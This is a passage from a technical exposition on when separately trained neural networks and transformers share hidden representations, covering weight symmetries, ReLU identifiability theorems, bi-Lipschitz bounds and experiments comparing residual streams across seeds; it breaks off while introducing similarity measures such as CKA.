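One further symmetry involves the whole transformer at once: the rotation of the residual stream that Barez and colleagues describe. Whether it is exact depends on the normalisation that precedes each block, which in many recent models is RMSNorm:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}$$

Here $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ is the root mean square of the coordinates of $x$, $\gamma$ is a vector with one learned gain per coordinate, and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication.

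The gains scale each coordinate separately, so applying them before a rotation can give a different result from applying them after it. For the vector (3, 4) and gains of 2 and 1, leaving out the division, which is the same in both cases, applying the gains gives (6, 4), and a quarter turn then gives (−4, 6). In the opposite order, the quarter turn gives (−4, 3) and the gains then give (−8, 3). So rotating the stream does not simply rotate the next block's input.

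However, the next operation multiplies the normalised vector by a matrix $W$, so we can multiply the gains into the columns of $W$ and set them all to 1. RMSNorm then only changes the vector's length, and this commutes with any rotation or reflection $R$. We can therefore multiply every token embedding, every unembedding and every matrix that writes to the stream by $R$, and replace every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream with $WR^\top$. The stream vector $x$ becomes $Rx$ at every layer, but the queries, keys, MLP activations and logits stay the same.

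Every layer must use the same $R$, because each block adds its output to a vector that passes through unchanged, and both must be in the same coordinates for the sum to be meaningful.

LayerNorm, the older normalisation that GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. A rotation remains a symmetry only if it maps that direction to itself or its opposite. For a 768-number stream, this reduces the degrees of freedom only slightly, from 294,528 to 293,761.

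*ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) relates a training method for language models to these rotations and to the query-key symmetry. The rotations would also explain why, in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, models trained from two seeds learn the same features up to a rotation.

All the changes so far reorder, rescale, shift or linearly mix the hidden activations, so a linear map plus a constant always takes one network's hidden vectors to the other's. If no such map connects two networks' hidden layers, the difference must have another source. The two XOR networks' hidden layers differ because the networks compute different functions, even though they agree on the four training inputs.

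### Does the function determine the weights?

Conversely, two networks that compute the same function on every input do not always have the same weights up to these symmetries. If a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any values. If two neurons have the same incoming weights, the function depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights. In both cases, a network with fewer neurons could compute the same function, so the original network is not minimal.

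Sussmann proved in 1992 that if two minimal tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function, they have the same number of neurons and their weights agree up to reordering and sign flips. A network is minimal if no network with fewer hidden neurons computes the same function. A function that needs two hidden neurons therefore has exactly eight settings of the weights in a two-neuron network, from two orders times four choices of sign. Zhao and colleagues list similar results for several other nonlinear functions, each under its own conditions.

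ReLU networks are harder, because a ReLU neuron is exactly linear on one side of its threshold and zero on the other. Its weights can be inferred from the network's function only where it switches between the two. The two-neuron network above is linear except along the lines $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ and $x_1 = x_2$, where its slope changes abruptly. Someone who could evaluate the function anywhere could find both lines, then work out each neuron's outgoing weight from the change of slope across its line, up to the usual rescaling.

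We still need to determine on which side of its line each neuron is active. Since $\mathrm{relu}(-z) = \mathrm{relu}(z) - z$, flipping a neuron keeps the kink in place but subtracts a linear function. The two-neuron network has no way to add that linear function back, so flipping either neuron or both would change the output. The function therefore determines the weights up to swapping and rescaling the neurons.

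With three neurons, the flips can cancel:

$$\mathrm{relu}(x_1) + \mathrm{relu}(x_2) + \mathrm{relu}(-x_1 - x_2) = \mathrm{relu}(-x_1) + \mathrm{relu}(-x_2) + \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2)$$

Flipping all three neurons subtracts $x_1 + x_2 - (x_1 + x_2) = 0$ from the output, so the original and flipped networks, which are the same size, agree on the whole plane. Neither has a redundant neuron, because the function has kinks along three different lines.

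| Input | Hidden layer, left side | Hidden layer, right side | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | 2 |
| (2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0, 2) | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| (−2, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | (2, 0, 0) | 2 |

The right-hand network merges the first two inputs and the left-hand network merges the last two, so no function maps either hidden layer to the other. This is a stronger example than XOR, where the networks agreed on only four inputs, but it requires the weights to cancel exactly. If the first outgoing weight on the left were 1.01 instead of 1, flipping all three neurons would leave an uncancelled term of $0.01x_1$.

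*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) rules out special cases by requiring generic weights. The boundaries where neurons switch on or off must intersect in general position, and products of the weight matrices, restricted to any set of active neurons, must have the highest possible rank. Almost all settings of the weights satisfy both requirements.

In a deeper network, the kinks also carry information about the order of the layers. The input to a second-layer neuron is piecewise linear, so the line where that neuron switches bends wherever it crosses a first-layer line. With generic weights, if two kinks from different layers cross and one bends, the bent one belongs to the later layer.

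Grillo and Montúfar use this to prove that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers all have a width of at least two has an open set of identifiable weights. A setting of the weights is identifiable if every other setting that gives the same function differs from it only by reordering and positive rescaling of neurons. "Open" means that small enough changes to any weights in the set stay inside it, so the set has positive volume. Earlier proofs covered only networks whose layers never get wider, or whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input.

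The proof builds suitable weights one layer at a time. In the region used for the construction, the kinks of each new layer run close together and cross every kink of the previous layer, but not one another. At least one neuron in every layer is active on every input in the region, because otherwise a later layer could output a constant there and hide the kinks of earlier layers. Small changes to the weights preserve these properties, so the set of weights with these properties is open.

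The theorem also determines such a network's functional dimension, which is the number of independent ways that small changes to its weights can change its function. Formally, it is the maximum rank of the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, taken over all weights and all finite sets of inputs. Grillo and Montúfar show that it equals the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons, because rescaling removes one dimension per hidden neuron. The two-neuron network has nine weights and biases, including an output bias of zero, so its functional dimension is seven.

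Without generic weights, even the layer that produces a kink can be ambiguous. Grillo and Montúfar give the example

$$f(x) = \min(0, \max(x_2 - x_1 + 1, -x_2)),$$

which has kinks along three rays that meet at (1, 0). They write down three networks that compute it. In each one, a different ray comes from the first hidden layer, and the other two come from the second.

### Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks

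Generic weights are not always identifiable, because some networks have hidden symmetries, which are changes to the weights that preserve the function but do more than reorder and rescale neurons. The simplest kind involves ReLU neurons that are always active and so act as linear functions. After the first hidden layer, every input to a neuron is zero or positive, so a neuron is always active if its weights and bias are all positive. If two neurons in the same layer are always active, we can replace their outputs with linear combinations of the two and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate, as with the values in an attention head, provided that both neurons stay active.

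Grillo and Montúfar prove that a smaller network cannot always replace one with this kind of freedom. For networks with at least two hidden layers, at least four neurons in the last hidden layer and at least two in every other layer, including the output, they find an open set of weights that are minimal but not identifiable. Two always-active neurons in the last hidden layer contribute a linear map of rank two, which no single neuron could do. Many such architectures therefore have positive volumes of both identifiable and non-identifiable weights.

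Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, describe all the symmetries of generic networks with two hidden layers, the first no wider than the input. ("Three-layer" counts the output layer.) Some of them change the hidden activations nonlinearly. For example, consider a second-layer neuron that computes

$$\mathrm{relu}(\mathrm{relu}(x_1) - \mathrm{relu}(x_2) - 1).$$

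It is active only when $x_1$ is above 1, so it can't detect that the first neuron switches at 0. We can move that threshold to −2 and correct the second-layer bias:

$$\mathrm{relu}(\mathrm{relu}(x_1 + 2) - \mathrm{relu}(x_2) - 3)$$

The two expressions are equal for all inputs. When $x_1$ is −1, 0 and 3, the first neuron's activations are 0, 0 and 3 in the old network and 1, 2 and 5 in the new one. The old hidden layer maps the inputs (−1, 0) and (0, 0) to the same vector and the new one maps them to different vectors, so no function maps the old layer's activations to the new layer's.

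In general, this happens when there is some first-layer neuron $j$ to which every second-layer neuron gives a positive weight, while its other weights and its bias are negative. Gegenfurtner and colleagues say that the second layer then hides neuron $j$'s threshold. If the second layer has only one neuron, there is a further symmetry, which flips other first-layer neurons and adjusts neuron $j$ to compensate. The same function is also

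$$\mathrm{relu}(\mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{relu}(-x_2) - 1).$$

The inputs (3, 1) and (4, 2) have different first-layer vectors in the original network, but both have (2, 0) in this one. The inputs (3, −1) and (3, −2) both have (3, 0) in the original, but have different vectors in this one. So neither hidden layer is a function of the other. This time the example doesn't depend on an exact coincidence, because small changes to the weights don't affect the pattern of signs, so every nearby network has a similar counterpart.

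Always-active neurons can also make nonlinear changes possible, by absorbing the linear function that appears when a neighbouring neuron flips. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are activations from the layer before, and so never negative, then

$$\mathrm{relu}(h_1 - h_2) + \mathrm{relu}(2h_1 + 2h_2 + 1) = \mathrm{relu}(h_2 - h_1) + \mathrm{relu}(3h_1 + h_2 + 1).$$

Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that if a generic, minimal layer has fewer always-active neurons than inputs and fewer than outputs, those neurons can only mix and shift.

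For these networks, identifiability depends only on the signs of the second-layer weights and biases. Generic weights are not identifiable exactly when some second-layer neuron's weights and bias are all negative or all positive, or when the second layer hides a threshold. With two neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second, there are eight sign patterns. One is all negative, one is all positive and two hide a threshold, so exactly half of the weight space is identifiable.

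In wider networks, the proportion depends on how the two widths compare, and Gegenfurtner and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds on it. With 10 neurons in each hidden layer, between 99.0% and 99.5% of the weight space is identifiable. With 10 neurons in the first and 1,000 in the second, the bounds are about 2% and 61%, because each extra second-layer neuron is another chance for all the signs to agree. Nearly all the failures come from neurons that are always active or always silent. Hidden thresholds cause almost none, because they require every second-layer neuron to have the same unusual pattern, which at 10 neurons per layer happens in less than one part in $10^{28}$ of the space. These are proportions of all possible weights, and training doesn't choose weights uniformly.

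### Identifiable pairs can form a non-identifiable network

Checking each pair of neighbouring layers is enough to check a deep network with polynomial nonlinearities, but Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that this approach fails for ReLU networks.

A chain of single neurons shows the idea of their construction:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(x),\qquad h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(1 - h_1),\qquad h_3 = \mathrm{relu}(5 - h_2)$$

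On their own, the last two neurons can take any real number as the input $h_1$. If $h_1$ is −10, then $h_2$ is 11 and the third neuron switches off, so its threshold is visible in the output. In the full chain, however, $h_1$ is never negative, so $h_2$ stays between 0 and 1 and the third neuron is always active. We could then change its bias from 5 to 7 and correct the next layer's bias without changing the output.

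The actual proof uses wider layers, so that each pair passes the test on signs. The second layer has negative weights and non-negative biases, which keeps its outputs within fixed limits. The third layer also has negative weights, but its biases are so large that its neurons never switch off within those limits. These neurons can therefore be mixed linearly without changing the network's function, even though each pair of layers is identifiable on its own. Whether a hidden layer is identifiable can thus depend on the range of values that the earlier layers together produce.

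### What the theorems require

If a network's weights are identifiable, any other network with the same architecture and function must match it at every hidden layer, up to the order and positive scale of the neurons. The output-layer theorem is weaker because it covers only the final embedding, and only up to an invertible linear map. But the hidden-layer result requires much stronger assumptions, so it doesn't imply that two arbitrary networks with the same outputs have matching hidden layers.

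The first is that the architecture is known. An extra hidden neuron with an outgoing weight of zero can change the hidden layer without affecting the output, as in the second XOR network. The function does limit the architecture somewhat. Grillo and Montúfar show that for an open set of weights, no shallower network with generic weights can compute the same function, however wide it is.

Both theorems also require more than generic weights, since some generic weights have hidden symmetries. Training can also produce weights that are not generic. In the six XOR solutions that Theiss and colleagues found, the incoming weights are parallel or opposite, so the first weight matrix has rank one instead of two, which violates the rank requirement.

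The most important condition is that the two networks agree exactly on every real-valued input. The arguments depend on locating kinks wherever they occur, including far from any data. Zhao and colleagues cite a result by Bona-Pellissier and colleagues that gives conditions under which agreement on part of the input space is enough, but a finite dataset isn't enough to determine exactly where a neuron switches. The agreement must also be exact because a neuron with an outgoing weight of one millionth barely affects the output, whatever its incoming weights are, so two networks can have almost the same function but completely different incoming weights for that neuron.

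A classifier's probabilities determine only the differences between its logits. A ReLU network with the same hidden layers computes the difference between each logit and a reference logit, so the theorems can apply to that network instead.

### Transformers

Transformers have many known symmetries, but it is unclear whether these are all of them. Zhao and colleagues describe the symmetries of attention, but they report completeness results only for tanh and other networks, not for transformers. Grillo and Montúfar say that work on classifying transformer symmetries has only started, and cite a 2025 paper by Tran and colleagues.

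A head without rotary encoding or biases depends on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$. If both matrices have full rank, any other pair of the same size with the same product must be $gW_Q$ and $g^{-\top}W_K$ for some invertible $g$, so the product determines the two matrices up to this query-key symmetry. It is harder to show that the model's function determines the product for every head when many heads and MLP blocks add their outputs to the same stream.

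Even a complete classification would not apply directly to language models as people use them. Their inputs are sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary, up to some maximum length. Two models could agree on all of these sequences and still respond differently to vectors that are not token embeddings. We could not then use a theorem that assumes agreement on all real-valued inputs to draw conclusions about their hidden layers.

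## Does a fixed output layer constrain the earlier layers?

A general argument shows that two networks with identical unembeddings and final embeddings can, in principle, differ in almost any way in their earlier layers. Real transformers have less freedom than the argument assumes, because a later block must be able to undo whatever an earlier block changed.

### Inserting a map and undoing it

Split a network at some hidden layer. The first part, $h$, maps an input to that layer, and the second part, $g$, maps the layer to the output. Now take any invertible map $T$ from the hidden space to itself, and replace $h$ with $T\circ h$ and $g$ with $g\circ T^{-1}$. The output stays the same for every input:

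$$g(T^{-1}(T(h(x)))) = g(h(x))$$

The hidden layer now contains $T(h(x))$ instead of $h(x)$, and $T$ need not be linear. For example, let $T(a, b) = (a, b + a^2)$, which we can undo by subtracting $a^2$ from the second coordinate. This moves the hidden vectors (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0) to (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The old vectors lie on a straight line and the new ones on a parabola, so no linear map takes the old vectors to the new ones, even if we add a constant.

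If $g$ and $h$ can be any functions, the output requires only that inputs with different outputs have different hidden vectors. For any hidden layer that meets this requirement, some $g$ gives the right outputs. The two-unit layers of the XOR networks both meet it, although no function maps either layer to the other.

### What a transformer can undo

In a real network, $T\circ h$ and $g\circ T^{-1}$ must also be functions that the architecture can compute. For example, a ReLU layer can't output negative activations, which rules out many choices of $T$. A transformer has only attention and MLP blocks, in fixed numbers and sizes, so it may have no spare neurons to compute $T$ or its inverse.

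The residual stream is a further restriction, because each block adds $F(z)$ to the stream vector $z$. If $T$ is a rotation, we can absorb it into the weights of the later blocks.

A nonlinear $T$ requires more computation. Suppose $T(a, b) = (a, b + |a|)$, and some later block adds 1 to $a$. That block must also add $|a + 1| - |a|$ to $b$ to keep the stream in its distorted form. This correction is 1 when $a$ is positive and −1 when $a$ is below −1, so the block needs extra neurons to compute it. Every other block that changes $a$ needs extra neurons for the same reason.

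The distortion could also be temporary. One MLP block could use two neurons to add $|a| = \mathrm{relu}(a) + \mathrm{relu}(-a)$ to $b$, and the next could use two more to subtract it. But normalisation rescales the stream to a fixed length before each block reads it, so the second block could usually cancel the first block's change only approximately.

In a standard transformer, even a rotation of the residual stream has to be the same at every layer, because the skip connections carry the stream past each block without converting between coordinates. The compression method *SliceGPT* (2024) computes a separate rotation for each layer, so its skip connections have to do this conversion.

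We can change the stream in a few ways without changing the model's function. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that we can place the stream inside a wider one, so the output doesn't determine the stream's width. In models with LayerNorm, subtracting the mean removes anything stored along the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so two models can differ in any way along that direction. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that we can also move this subtraction into the neighbouring weights. The rewritten model uses RMSNorm, and we can then apply any rotation to its stream.

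### Directions that last and directions that later blocks erase

Blocks only add to the residual stream, so the output constrains only the sum of an earlier layer's vector and everything later blocks add. If one model has an extra $\delta(x)$ in its stream at layer 6 compared with another, but its later blocks add $\delta(x)$ less in total, the two models still end with the same vector.

Two models whose streams hold three numbers can produce the same final vector from different vectors at layer 6. In the first model, the stream at layer 6 is $(p, q, 0)$, where $p$ and $q$ depend on the input. A later block reads $q$ and adds $(0, -q, 2q)$, so the final vector is $(p, 0, 2q)$. In the second model, the stream at layer 6 is $(p, 0, 0)$. A later attention block gets $q$ from another token's position and adds $2q$ to the third coordinate, which gives the same final vector. At layer 6, only the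 first model has $q$ at this position.

The first coordinate is different because no block after layer 6 writes to it in either model. Its value at layer 6 is therefore its final value, and any theorem about the final embedding applies to it there too. But this argument requires knowing that later blocks leave the coordinate unchanged in both models. A third model could write $p$ only in its last block, and we couldn't tell this from the final embedding.

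We can look for persistent directions by decoding an earlier layer as if it were the last. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does this by applying the final normalisation and the unembeddings to the stream at an earlier layer. In GPT-2, the predictions decoded this way tend to move gradually towards the model's final prediction from layer to layer. So part of the final embedding is already present, in the same coordinates, well before the last layer.

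The logit lens works poorly on some other models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens in 2023. Before decoding a layer, it applies a linear map plus a constant, trained separately for each layer to reproduce the final prediction. It decodes earlier layers more reliably than the logit lens does. If the tuned lens succeeds at a layer where the logit lens fails, the layer contains information about the prediction, but not in the coordinates that the unembeddings use.

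In the three-number example, suppose the unembeddings read only the first and third coordinates. At layer 6 of the first model, the logit lens would not reveal $q$, but the tuned lens could learn to move $2q$ into the third coordinate. In the second model, neither lens would reveal $q$ unless it can be inferred from $p$. The lenses also don't reveal intermediate results that have no simple relation to the output, because the tuned lens is trained only to match the final prediction. So neither lens can show that two models' earlier layers match as a whole.

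Even the block just before the final embedding is only partly determined. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, considers a toy model in which an MLP block with 32 tanh neurons and a skip connection produces the final states. The block's inputs are 64-dimensional vectors that all lie in an eight-dimensional subspace. According to the paper's proposition, the final states determine the block only through its behaviour on that subspace, and only up to symmetries.

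The block's input matrix has 2,048 weights, but 1,792 degrees of freedom (87.5%) concern directions in which the inputs never vary, so they can take any values. Changing them doesn't affect the activations because each neuron still gets the same input. In a second example, which does change the hidden layer, Khilar adds two neurons that cancel each other exactly, so the layer grows from 32 neurons to 34 with no effect on the final states. These examples show that the final states don't determine these parts of the block, but the paper doesn't prove that the final states determine everything else about it.

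### A guarantee when later layers preserve distances

Nelson and colleagues, in work presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, prove a positive result for earlier layers. They add an assumption about $g$, the part of the network between the hidden layer and the output: it must nearly preserve the distances between nearby vectors. Formally, $g$ is locally $(1 + L)$-bi-Lipschitz if every hidden vector $z$ has a neighbourhood in which all $z'$ satisfy

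$$\frac{1}{1+L}\,\|z - z'\| \;\le\; \|g(z) - g(z')\| \;\le\; (1+L)\,\|z - z'\|.$$

If $L = 0$, the map preserves these distances exactly. If $L = 0.1$, it stretches or shrinks them by a factor of at most 1.1.

Suppose two trained networks have exactly the same outputs, and their second parts $g$ and $g'$ both satisfy this condition. The theorem then gives a rigid map $U$, made up of rotations, reflections and shifts, such that for almost every input

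$$\|h'(x) - U(h(x))\| \le c_D\,\sqrt{2L + L^2}\;\Delta.$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the first parts of the two networks. $D$ is the number of coordinates in the hidden layer, $\Delta$ is the largest distance between two of its vectors, and $c_D$ is a constant that depends only on $D$. The theorem also assumes that $g$ is smooth and maps different hidden vectors to different outputs, and that the hidden vectors fill a convex region, which contains the line segment between any two of its points.

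The proof begins with the map from the insertion argument. Since $g(h(x)) = g'(h'(x))$, the map $T = g'^{-1}\circ g$ takes the first network's hidden vectors to the second's. Each of the two maps that make up $T$ changes small distances by a factor of at most $1 + L$, so $T$ changes them by at most $(1 + L)^2$. In a convex region we can divide the line between two distant points into small steps and add them up, so the same factor applies to all distances. No distance therefore changes by more than

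$$\left((1 + L)^2 - 1\right)\Delta = (2L + L^2)\,\Delta.$$

The last step applies a theorem of Alestalo, Trotsenko and Väisälä. If a map changes no distance by more than $\eta\Delta$, some exactly distance-preserving map is within $c_D\sqrt{\eta}\,\Delta$ of it everywhere. Setting $\eta = 2L + L^2$ gives the bound.

This rules out most of the maps we could otherwise insert. Suppose $g$ preserves distances exactly and we insert $T(a, b) = (a, b + a^2)$. Near $a = 1$, the new second part $g\circ T^{-1}$ stretches some small distances by a factor of about 2.41, so $L$ is at least 1.41. With $L$ at about 0.01, we could insert only a much gentler bend, such as $b + 0.01a^2$ for $a$ between −1 and 1.

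However, the guarantee weakens very quickly as $L$ grows. Nelson and colleagues give $c_3 \approx 18.8$, which leads to these bounds for a layer of three numbers:

| $L$ | $\sqrt{2L + L^2}$ | Bound on the error, $D = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 2.7Δ |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 8.6Δ |
| 1 | 1.73 | 32.6Δ |

None of these bounds is informative, because shifting one network's hidden vectors so that the two networks agree on a single input already limits the error on any other input to the sum of the two diameters, which is about 2Δ when $L = 0.01$. To guarantee an error below a tenth of the diameter in three dimensions, $L$ would have to be about 0.000014. The constant $c_D$ doesn't get smaller in higher dimensions, and language models have hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

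The true error may be much smaller than the bound. In one dimension with $L = 0.01$, the slope of $T$ is within about 2% of 1 or −1, so after we align one end of the interval, the error is at most about 0.02Δ, while the theorem's bound is 0.36Δ. The theorem identifies a property that keeps hidden layers similar, but its constants are too large to explain the agreement that researchers measure in real networks.

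### Layers that discard information

If $g$ sends two different hidden vectors to the same output, it can't satisfy the condition, because it has no inverse and the proof's construction of $T$ fails. Network A for XOR fails this way because it sends the hidden vectors (0, 0) and (2, 1) to the same value. If $g$ keeps different vectors distinct but brings nearby ones closer together by a factor of, say, 100, $L$ must be at least 99.

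Classifiers have to discard a lot of information. The direction a cat is facing may help in finding its ears, but it shouldn't affect the final label. The number of dimensions also forces some loss. A ten-class classifier has only nine independent logit differences, so if the hidden vectors fill a 512-dimensional region, any smooth map from them to those nine numbers gives some different vectors the same output.

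Erasing a direction in the residual stream doesn't always lose information. In the three-number example, the later block turns $(p, q, 0)$ into $(p, 0, 2q)$, which keeps $q$ but doubles distances along it. Skip connections help preserve information because $z + F(z)$ has an inverse whenever $F$ changes slowly enough. Nelson and colleagues cite evidence that skip connections, weight decay and other common techniques push networks towards preserving distances, but they acknowledge that the condition is hard to test.

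The convexity assumption fails for language models, because finitely many possible inputs give only a finite set of separate hidden vectors. The proof needs this assumption. If the hidden vectors form two separate clusters, $T$ could rotate one cluster and leave the other alone. This would preserve all distances within each cluster, so $L$ could be 0, but no single rigid map would agree with $T$ on both clusters.

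Language models also don't quite meet the proof's requirement of identifiable outputs. The outputs have to match exactly, but the final embeddings of two equivalent models match only up to an invertible linear map $A$. The map between their hidden layers is then $g'^{-1}\circ A\circ g$, which can distort distances as much as $A$ does. In their appendix on language models, Nelson and colleagues apply the theorem on the basis of linear identifiability, without accounting for $A$. Treating the logit differences as the output would avoid this problem, since they are exactly the same in equivalent models, but the unembedding matrix would then have to nearly preserve distances too.

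### Tests on autoencoders and pretrained models

Nelson and colleagues tested the predicted relationship on autoencoders, which compress an input to a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Their autoencoders compressed images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset to two numbers. The weight matrices were orthogonal and therefore preserved lengths, so only the nonlinearity could distort distances in the decoder. They used leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a constant $\alpha$ instead of setting them to zero. With three such layers, $1 + L$ is at most $1/\alpha^3$, which is 1 for $\alpha = 1$, about 1.37 for $\alpha = 0.9$ and 8 for $\alpha = 0.5$.

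They trained ten pairs of autoencoders at each of six values of $\alpha$ and dropped 11 of the 60 pairs for poor reconstruction. For each remaining pair, they matched the two-unit layers with the best rigid map. The average matching error fell towards zero as the measured $L$ approached zero. The pattern was the same when they trained separate models for each digit, so digit classes changing places between runs didn't cause it.

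This supports the direction of the theorem, but the test is easy. At $\alpha = 1$ the whole autoencoder is linear, and the best linear autoencoder of this kind projects the images onto their two directions of greatest variation, up to a rotation, so two runs would match there regardless of the new theorem. Changing $\alpha$ also changes what the network can learn, and the networks that preserved distances best were worse at reconstructing images.

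In a second test, Nelson and colleagues compared pretrained models, including the two copies of Pythia-160M. According to the appendix, they compared final embeddings for two of the three kinds of model. Only the comparison of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, tests an earlier layer. It uses the encoder's output averaged over all the patches of an image.

| Models compared | Layer | Permutation | Rigid map | Linear map |
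|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Final embedding | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | Encoder output | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | Encoder output | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18 (image classifier) | Final embedding | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

The numbers are average errors as a fraction of the representation's diameter, and the rigid maps could also rescale the whole space. The masked autoencoders match better than the other models. However, the theorem predicts a match up to a rigid map, and a general linear map removes more than half of the error that a rigid map leaves. Two runs therefore seem to learn similar information with noticeably different distances. The comparison favors linear maps, though, because they have more free parameters and the errors are measured on the same data used to fit them.

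Nelson and colleagues resolved part of the rotation without comparing the models. They applied independent component analysis to each model separately to find axes along which the data are as statistically independent as possible. They then only had to match the axes and their signs between the models. For the first pair of masked autoencoders, this achieved 59% of the improvement that the best rigid map makes over a permutation, and for Pythia-160M it achieved 25%.

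### Rotated residual streams

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, independent researcher Jordan McCann tested what happens when networks share their input and output layers. The networks were two-layer transformers with 104,448 parameters and a residual stream of 64 numbers. They took sequences of three types of bracket as input and, at each position, output the current token, the number of open brackets and whether the sequence was still valid.

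McCann trained one network normally, then trained four more from different seeds with the first network's embeddings and unembeddings copied in and frozen. If a fixed output layer determined the coordinates of the earlier layers, the five residual streams should have matched directly.

To compare them, McCann used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs each stream vector as a sum of a few feature directions. He scored the reconstructions by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average vector. A sparse autoencoder trained on the first network scored below 0 on the others at every internal point of the stream. McCann then fitted a single rotation between each pair of streams and ran the test again. He repeated the experiment with nine seeds of Pythia-70m, which has a stream of 512 numbers, and with five bracket networks that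 shared no weights.

| Networks | Explained variance before rotation | After rotation | Size of rotation | Size of a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket task, frozen input and output layers | Below 0 | 0.976 to 0.990 | 9.4 to 10.7 | 11.3 |
| Bracket task, nothing shared | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 | 10.8 to 11.25 | 11.3 |
| Pythia-70m | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 | 31.99 on average | 32.0 |

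Freezing the input and output layers reduced the size of the rotation only slightly. Size here is the square root of the summed squared differences between the rotation matrix and the identity matrix, so it is 0 when there is no rotation. The result may understate the effect of freezing, because the fitting procedure picks an essentially arbitrary rotation in directions where the activations hardly vary, which increases the measured size.

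McCann also found that the Pythia rotations are statistically indistinguishable from random ones. We can infer little from this about what the models have in common. Random initial weights have no preferred orientation, so we would expect a random-looking rotation between two runs even if they had learned unrelated features.

The high scores after rotation are also weaker evidence than they seem, because random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on the bracket networks too. So a high score mainly requires the two streams to vary by similar amounts along matching directions.

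A more demanding test checks whether the same features are active on the same inputs. For Pythia-70m, the average correlation between a feature's activity in two models rose from at most 0.08 before rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after, depending on the layer. For the bracket networks, it was between 0.27 and 0.74 after rotation, compared with at least 0.96 within a single network. The rotation accounts for part of the difference between seeds, but much of the difference remains.

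One result is hard to reconcile with the rest. McCann reports that before any rotation, the feature directions of sparse autoencoders trained on different Pythia seeds match with an average cosine similarity above 0.9. If the streams differ by a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best match among about 4,000 features should have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2. The sparse autoencoders might have started from the same initial weights and stayed close to them, which would make their directions similar regardless of what the models had learned.

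The frozen layers did affect some directions. McCann computed vectors as the difference between the first network's average activations on two kinds of input, then added them to the other networks' residual streams. A vector that shifts the reported bracket depth, a direction the shared unembeddings read directly, worked almost as well in the other networks as in the first. A vector for marking an invalid sequence as valid had to be added at about four times the strength. A vector that amplified an internal signal about closing brackets disrupted the other networks at a strength that had no effect in the first. These results fit the distinction between directions that last until the output and directions that only later blocks use.

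The weights didn't match even after McCann searched for the best alignment over the networks' weight-space symmetries, including rotations of the whole stream. For the frozen-layer networks, the mean squared difference in the worst-matching weight matrix was between 0.26 and 0.30, well above McCann's threshold of 0.001 for a match. Some of the mismatch may be unimportant, since two of the eight attention heads had almost no effect on the output and their weights could vary freely.

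The search may also have missed better alignments. When McCann used it to match weights and activations together, it found rotations that were worse on both than those it had found by matching weights alone. The earlier rotations had a lower combined error, so a successful search would have done at least as well.

Finally, McCann replaced each component's output with its average and measured how much the loss rose. If the networks computed their answers in the same way, the same components should matter in each. But the effects in the first network correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 with those in the others, although the networks gave nearly the same predictions. With only ten components (eight attention heads and two MLP blocks), one or two could account for much of the disagreement.

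## How similar are the hidden layers of separately trained networks?

Researchers usually compare two networks by running both on the same inputs and collecting the vectors from a hidden layer of each network as the rows of a matrix. They then compute a similarity score for the two matrices. Every score ignores some differences and counts others, so two studies that use different scores can reach opposite conclusions about the same networks.

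### What each measure ignores

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two matrices, with each column's mean subtracted so that a constant shift has no effect. Linear regression finds the linear map that best predicts $Y$ from $X$ and reports the share of the variance it explains. It ignores any invertible linear map, which is the same freedom that the output-layer theorems leave. Procrustes analysis allows only a rotation or reflection, usually with one overall rescaling, so it counts uneven stretching as a difference.

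Centered kernel alignment (CKA) doesn't fit a map. It compares the inner products between inputs in one layer with those in the other. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 if the layers differ only by a rotation, reflection or overall rescaling, and 0 if no coordinate of one layer correlates with any coordinate of the other.

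Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses even less of the geometry. For each input, it finds the $k$ closest other inputs in each layer and calculates what fraction of them the two layers share. The score is this fraction averaged over all inputs, and it does not depend on how far away the neighbours are.

Four pictures are enough to compare the measures. Suppose the first network's layer maps a cat to (1, 0), a dog to (0, 1), a ship to (−1, 0) and a truck to (0, −1), and the second network's layer is the same except that its first coordinate is 1.5 times as large. Then

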